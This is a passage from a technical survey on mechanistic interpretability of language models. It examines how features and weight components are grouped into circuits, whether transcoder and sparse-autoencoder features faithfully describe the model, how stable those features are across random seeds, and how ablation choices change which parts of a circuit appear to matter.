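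The rate of 97 in 100 is weaker evidence than the steering, because GPT-5 mini saw the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. It presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it could have looked for Texas features. But the features still had to be in the graph, and sometimes the annotator reports things that the prompt does not suggest. For the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", it found several groups about rivers, although the text mentions no water. Gemma continued the prompt with "Fork" and then "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues found this example by having a language model filter 1,000 annotated graphs down to 10, of which they judged two interesting. They did not present a steering test for it.

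### Grouping weight components

People can also group the components of a model's weights, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes a way to do so without reading any labels. It treats grouping as a problem of data compression. If a group is in use on a token, anyone describing the computation has to name the group and describe its contents. For $k$ groups, the total cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

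where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group $i$ is necessary, $r_i$ is the number of rank-one components in the group, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of describing each component. The algorithm starts with every component in a group of its own and repeatedly merges pairs, usually choosing a merge that lowers the cost most, until further merging would raise it.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two single components are each in use on 100 tokens. Describing them separately takes 2 × 100 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α bits. If they are always in use together, the merged group takes 100 × (10 + 2α) = 1,000 + 200α bits (ignoring the tiny change in $k$), so merging saves 1,000 bits. If they overlap on only 50 tokens, the merged group is in use on 150 tokens and takes 1,500 + 300α bits, so merging saves bits only if α is below 5.

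A person's expectations can influence this procedure less than the others, although someone still has to choose α. But it groups components that the model uses together, whether or not they do the same thing, so it could merge two with opposite effects, like the two features in the earlier toy example that were always active together. The paper rarely used clustering because the individual components were usually interpretable without it.

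### Ungrouped features and temporary groups

The features that grouping leaves out still seem to matter once the groups are fixed. Birardi and Paulo's eight groups for the Dallas prompt contain 458 of the 1,182 features and carry 53% of the influence that travels from the prompt to the output. The hand-made version, with 21 features in five groups, carries 30%. Patel and colleagues grouped about 208 features per graph, and the graphs typically had around 585.

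Birardi and Paulo omit features whose role or name changes too much between test sentences, and Patel and colleagues omit those whose descriptions seem irrelevant or uninformative. None of these methods omits a feature because it has no effect. The swap experiments used random features from outside the labelled groups as controls, and changing them usually destroyed the original answer. This is indirect evidence that the omitted features matter, though the interventions were strong enough to disrupt almost anything. A fairer test would keep the groups at their normal activations and replace each omitted feature with its average activation.

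Many groups are also specific to a single prompt. When Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts, 119 features were in the same group in both and 29 changed groups. Of those 29, 15 were in "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. These features presumably help to produce the name of any capital, so the label "say Austin" only describes the answer to one prompt.

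Across all pairs of state graphs, 76.6% of shared features kept their group, 16.2% changed groups in a way that made sense for the new question, and 7.3% changed inconsistently. For questions about books, 39.7% changed inconsistently, but Birardi and Paulo suspect that their method of matching literary names caused much of this. A group can still be a sound explanation of the prompt it was made for, but it is misleading to treat it as a permanent part of the model. For example, it would be a mistake to assume that removing "say Austin" would affect only answers about Texas.

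### Are the members interchangeable?

Suppose a "Texas" group has three features that add 3, 2 and 1 to the input of "say Austin", for a total of 6. Testing conditional irrelevance requires changing the mix of members while keeping the total fixed. An experimenter could silence the first feature and double the other two, since 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. Doubling or removing the whole group would not test this, because the total would become 12 or 0. If the members are interchangeable, the probabilities of "Austin" and the other likely answers should barely change when the mix does. The experimenter would have to let attention and the later layers respond normally, because a frozen replacement model would give "say Austin" the same direct input by construction.

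Most published tests change whole groups:

| Test | What the experimenters changed or compared | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and swaps (Lindsey and colleagues) | All features in a group together | The group matters, and its label predicts the new answer |
| Steering to zero or double (Arora and colleagues; Patel and colleagues) | All members by the same factor | The group matters |
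| Swaps with controls (Birardi and Paulo) | Whole groups, in several combinations | The groups matter more than comparable sets of features |
| Opposite output effects (Arora and colleagues) | Estimated effects of pairs within a cluster | Members do not work directly against one another |
| Partial groups (Birardi and Paulo) | The 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of 67 features | Whether a few members can stand in for the rest |

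Only the last two tests examine a group's members, and neither holds the total fixed. The test for opposite effects can rule out a bad group, but passing it doesn't show that a group is good. ADAG's similarity measure has the same limit, because cosine similarity ignores size. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and 1 to that of "Texas" per unit of activation, and another adds 1 and 0.5. Their output profiles are identical by this measure, but moving a unit of activation from the first neuron to the second lowers the logit of "Austin" by 1.

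The test of partial groups used the features that redirect the model to Facebook's founder. Amplifying all 67 sometimes produced "Mark Zuckerberg", but amplifying only the 10 most influential never did, at any of four strengths. If the features were interchangeable, a few of them at a higher strength should have been enough. The result could also mean that the most influential features were the wrong ones to keep, or that amplifying a few features so strongly pushed the model into an unnatural state, since some outputs were garbled. In the Dallas comparison, however, about 4 hand-picked features redirected the model almost as often as 96.5 automatically chosen ones. Most of the extra features seem to have been unnecessary for that answer, though they may matter for other things the model does.

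Grouping features by meaning is harder for arithmetic. When Patel and colleagues applied their annotator to sums, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. For example, a group labelled "numbers" would merge the features for a sum's last digit with those for its approximate size. These features determine different parts of the answer, even if their descriptions look similar.

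## Do learned nodes describe the model or the method that found them?

Grouping features helps only if the features correspond to something in the model. They come from a second network that researchers trained to imitate part of the model, and this network can produce the same outputs in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this the problem of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps.

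### The replacement-network objection

A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP layer it imitates and often uses a different nonlinearity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that it can therefore compute things the layer could not, so its features may reflect the transcoder's own form. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a replacement of the right form, but only if they already knew roughly how the model computes. Weight components avoid the problem because any set of them adds up to weights the original architecture could have had.

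*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model that computes a known Boolean function, and found that they can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. Training might favour this because it can make the features sparser. Suppose layer 1 writes a signal $p$ when two inputs are both on, and layer 2 writes $q$ whenever it reads $p$. A faithful dictionary needs two active features, one per layer. A single cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write both $p$ and $q$, which is sparser and still reconstructs both layers perfectly. But according to the resulting graph, blocking $p$ would leave $q$ intact, while in the model it would remove $q$ too.

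*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a related failure in a four-layer language model. The researchers trained transcoders to preserve the model's final output, some on the model's original activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They then replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders at once. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose from its original value of 2.71.

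| Nodes | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 at worst | 0.32 at best |
| Weight components | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently learned to correct one another's errors, which is not part of the model's computation. This should affect ordinary transcoders less, because they learn to match each layer's output and have less opportunity to compensate for one another.

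### A lookup table that reproduces every output

Reproducing the model's outputs with few nodes is not enough, even when the nodes are pieces of the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows this with a deliberately useless decomposition:

1. For every training input $x$, invent a weight component $\theta_x$ that gives the model's output on $x$ when it is the only component present.
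2. Declare that the model uses $\theta_x$ on $x$ and on no other input.
3. Add one last component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and declare that the model never uses it.

The components add up to the model's weights, each input needs only one of them, and every training output is exactly right. But they form a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the model, and it is no use on new inputs.

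The proposed remedy is to require that the unused components be removable in any combination, not just all together. Suppose the whole model multiplies its input by 3, and there are two training inputs. The lookup table then has components of 3, 3 and −3. On the first input, the first component alone gives the right answer, and so do all three together. But keeping only the first two multiplies the input by 6, and keeping only the first and last multiplies it by 0, so the table fails the requirement. A single component of 3, used on both inputs, meets it.

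The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one prompt and another set explains it on a second prompt, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In the lookup table, the two sets would interfere with each other.

### Applying the test to its authors

VPD, the decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trains its components to meet this requirement. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unused components whose full or partial removal most changes the model's output. The paper then evaluates the finished decomposition with adversaries that search for longer.

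| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 40 means the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The adversary can remove only components that VPD has marked as unimportant, so some combinations of them evidently matter. For example, the model completes the prompt "< u , v" with ">". A graph of 14 components gave the same answer when the researchers scaled every component by its estimated importance, but it failed completely against an adversary.

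The researchers reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose that 1,000 unused circuits each add a little noise to a score, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, but an adversary that removes only the negative circuits raises the score by 5, even though the model uses none of them. To prevent this, they make the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, because noise should differ from text to text. They had already applied this restriction when they measured the divergence of 40.2, so noise on individual texts is unlikely to explain all of it.

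They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might realistically make, and admit that they do not know how much robustness is enough. Ordinary removals do far less damage. Removing random amounts of the unused components raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and removing them all raised it to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training compute. Attention heads are no more robust when researchers search for the most damaging removals, as the worst-case test of Wang and colleagues' circuit showed.

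### An attribution graph is not an algorithm

Even a graph with the right nodes may leave out how they interact. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced others on one prompt. A computational graph would contain the rules for these interactions, so someone could use it to calculate the output for a new input.

Suppose nodes A and C have activations of 2 and 1, node B has an activation of 2, and the graph attributes all of B to A. This graph fits both a rule where B copies A and a rule where B takes the larger of A and C. If A falls to 0, B falls to 0 under the first rule but only to 1 under the second.

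*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that its own graphs are of this kind and cannot produce the model's output without the model. Transcoder graphs come somewhat closer to doing so, because their edges use fixed weights and the corrected replacement model can run on the prompt. But the replacement model uses attention patterns and errors copied from the original model, and a new prompt would require new copies.

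Influence also doesn't always pass along a chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. So an edge from A to B and another from B to the output do not establish that the output depends on A. Each edge is best read as a local claim unless all of A's influence has to pass through B.

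A graph's contents also depend on its target. The circuit that Marks and colleagues drew for continuing numbered lists contains a feature for moving to the next item, with nothing leading into it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* reran their method with that feature's activation as the target. The new graph had features for particular numbers, leading to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. These belong in an explanation of how the model counts, but the original graph left them out because their effect on the final answer was too small to pass its threshold.

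### What changes with the seed and the width

The features in a learned dictionary depend partly on the random weights that training starts from, as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those starting weights. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features that the model uses.

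Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial defence of learned nodes in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most of the failures to match came from a smaller group of features that reappeared in almost no other dictionary. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments or punctuation. Removing many of them hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency.

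Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise either. In a plane, for example, three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can produce any vector with at most two active, and so can three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no features match even though both sets describe the same plane. For features like these, the subspace is a better node than any one direction.

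The 30% and 75% figures estimate different quantities because the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes. Neither study settles whether a recurring feature is part of the model, because a method with a consistent bias would produce the same error with every seed.

Weight components have the same problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared pairs of decompositions with different seeds. It matched each node to its most similar counterpart and averaged the cosine similarities.

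| Nodes | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| Weight components, directions they read | 0.52 |
| Weight components, directions they write | 0.48 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
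| Weight components before training, either direction | 0.13 |

Ordinary transcoders were therefore the most reproducible. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than consistency. They may be right, but in that case a circuit of weight components is one of several possible accounts of the model.

Weight components depended less on the size of the dictionary than transcoder features did. When the number of available components was raised from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000, so many had split into narrower versions. The corresponding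 figure for weight components was 2.7%. The number of nodes in a transcoder circuit thus depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### How far validation answers the charge

Defenders of learned features can reply that they test their graphs on the original model. For example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, a test that features describing only the transcoder would be unlikely to pass. But such tests don't cover long chains or every feature in a graph. They also wouldn't rule out a shortcut like the cross-layer feature that writes both $p$ and $q$, unless the experimenter intervened on $p$ alone.

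Researchers also report how often the replacement model's top prediction matches the original's. The two matched only half the time in Ameisen and colleagues' test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks under study. A low match rate is a warning, but a high one is limited evidence that the two models share a mechanism, since the lookup table would match on 100% of its training inputs.

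Shabalin and Piotrowski also think that changing a replacement model should have the same effect as changing the original. Their finding that many transcoder features match neurons further supports the view that learned nodes describe the model, since those features at least have a counterpart in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which trains a transcoder to respond to changes as the original does by penalising differences between their derivatives. Two functions with the same value and derivatives at a point will respond alike to small changes there, though not necessarily to large ones.

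### Architectural nodes are not exempt

Heads and neurons are parts of the model, but a circuit made of them may still be one of many that reproduce the model's behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input.

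They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The ambiguity comes from choosing which activations count as "on". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Consistency with later neurons rules out some interpretations, but many remain.

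Starting from an algorithm did not produce a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell as a network had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four. This is some reason to hope that language models, which have to do many things with the same parts, are less ambiguous than the toy networks. The counts also exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single idle connection. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger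 network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, several circuits may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a model. The same point came up in the dispute over misleading subspace patches. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to claim that the model computes XOR in one particular way.

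### Causes that ablation hides

Ablating one node at a time can also miss redundant parts of a circuit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and any one of them would be enough to produce the effect, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same time. In preemption, one cause prevents another from acting, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do with their backups.

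Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the known cause and see what takes over. With overdetermination, there is no such hint about where to look. Researchers can address this by activating a node on prompts where it is normally inactive, as well as ablating it where it is active, or by ablating sets of nodes. The paper notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes produce one effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect.

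The choice of ablation can change which head seems to matter. Suppose head A writes 5 on every prompt, head B writes 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the model's score is A + B − 5.

| Ablation | Change in score from ablating A | Change in score from ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5 | 1 |
| Set to the average over both kinds of prompt | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks head A first because later parts of the model rely on its constant output. Mean ablation measures no effect for A and identifies B as the head that distinguishes the answers. Both results are correct, but only B's output explains why the model outputs "yes" on one prompt and "no" on another.

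The average is not always neutral either. If two neurons' activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is its centre, a state they never reach. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that ablating weights avoids choosing a baseline for activations. However, removing a weight component sets its output to zero, which raises a similar question if later layers rely on a constant contribution from it.

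### What would settle the matter

The most direct test is to apply each method to a model whose computation is already known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which each MLP layer's output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder reconstructed that output with 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and the average cosine similarity between its features and the true vectors was 52.6% higher. This favours transcoders over SAEs, but a model built from sparse sums also suits methods designed to find sparse sums. A harder test would include computations that are not sparse and computations with several steps, to check whether a method merges several steps into one.

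For ordinary models, an experimenter could train several dictionaries with different seeds and widths, draw a graph from each for the same prompts, and record each graph's predictions for the same set of changes to the original model's activations. If the predictions agreed and were correct while the features differed, the reliable nodes would be the subspaces or groups that the features share. If the predictions disagreed, the graphs would describe the dictionaries rather than the model.

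The requirement that any combination of omitted nodes be removable could apply to every kind of circuit. After choosing a circuit of heads, neurons, features or weight components, the experimenter would replace random subsets of the omitted nodes with their averages, then let an adversary choose the subsets. The adversary should have the same search budget for each kind of node and use the same subset across many prompts, so that it cannot exploit noise. Fixing the permitted change in output beforehand would also help. A circuit that passed could still be one of several, but the search would have found no combination of omitted nodes that mattered.
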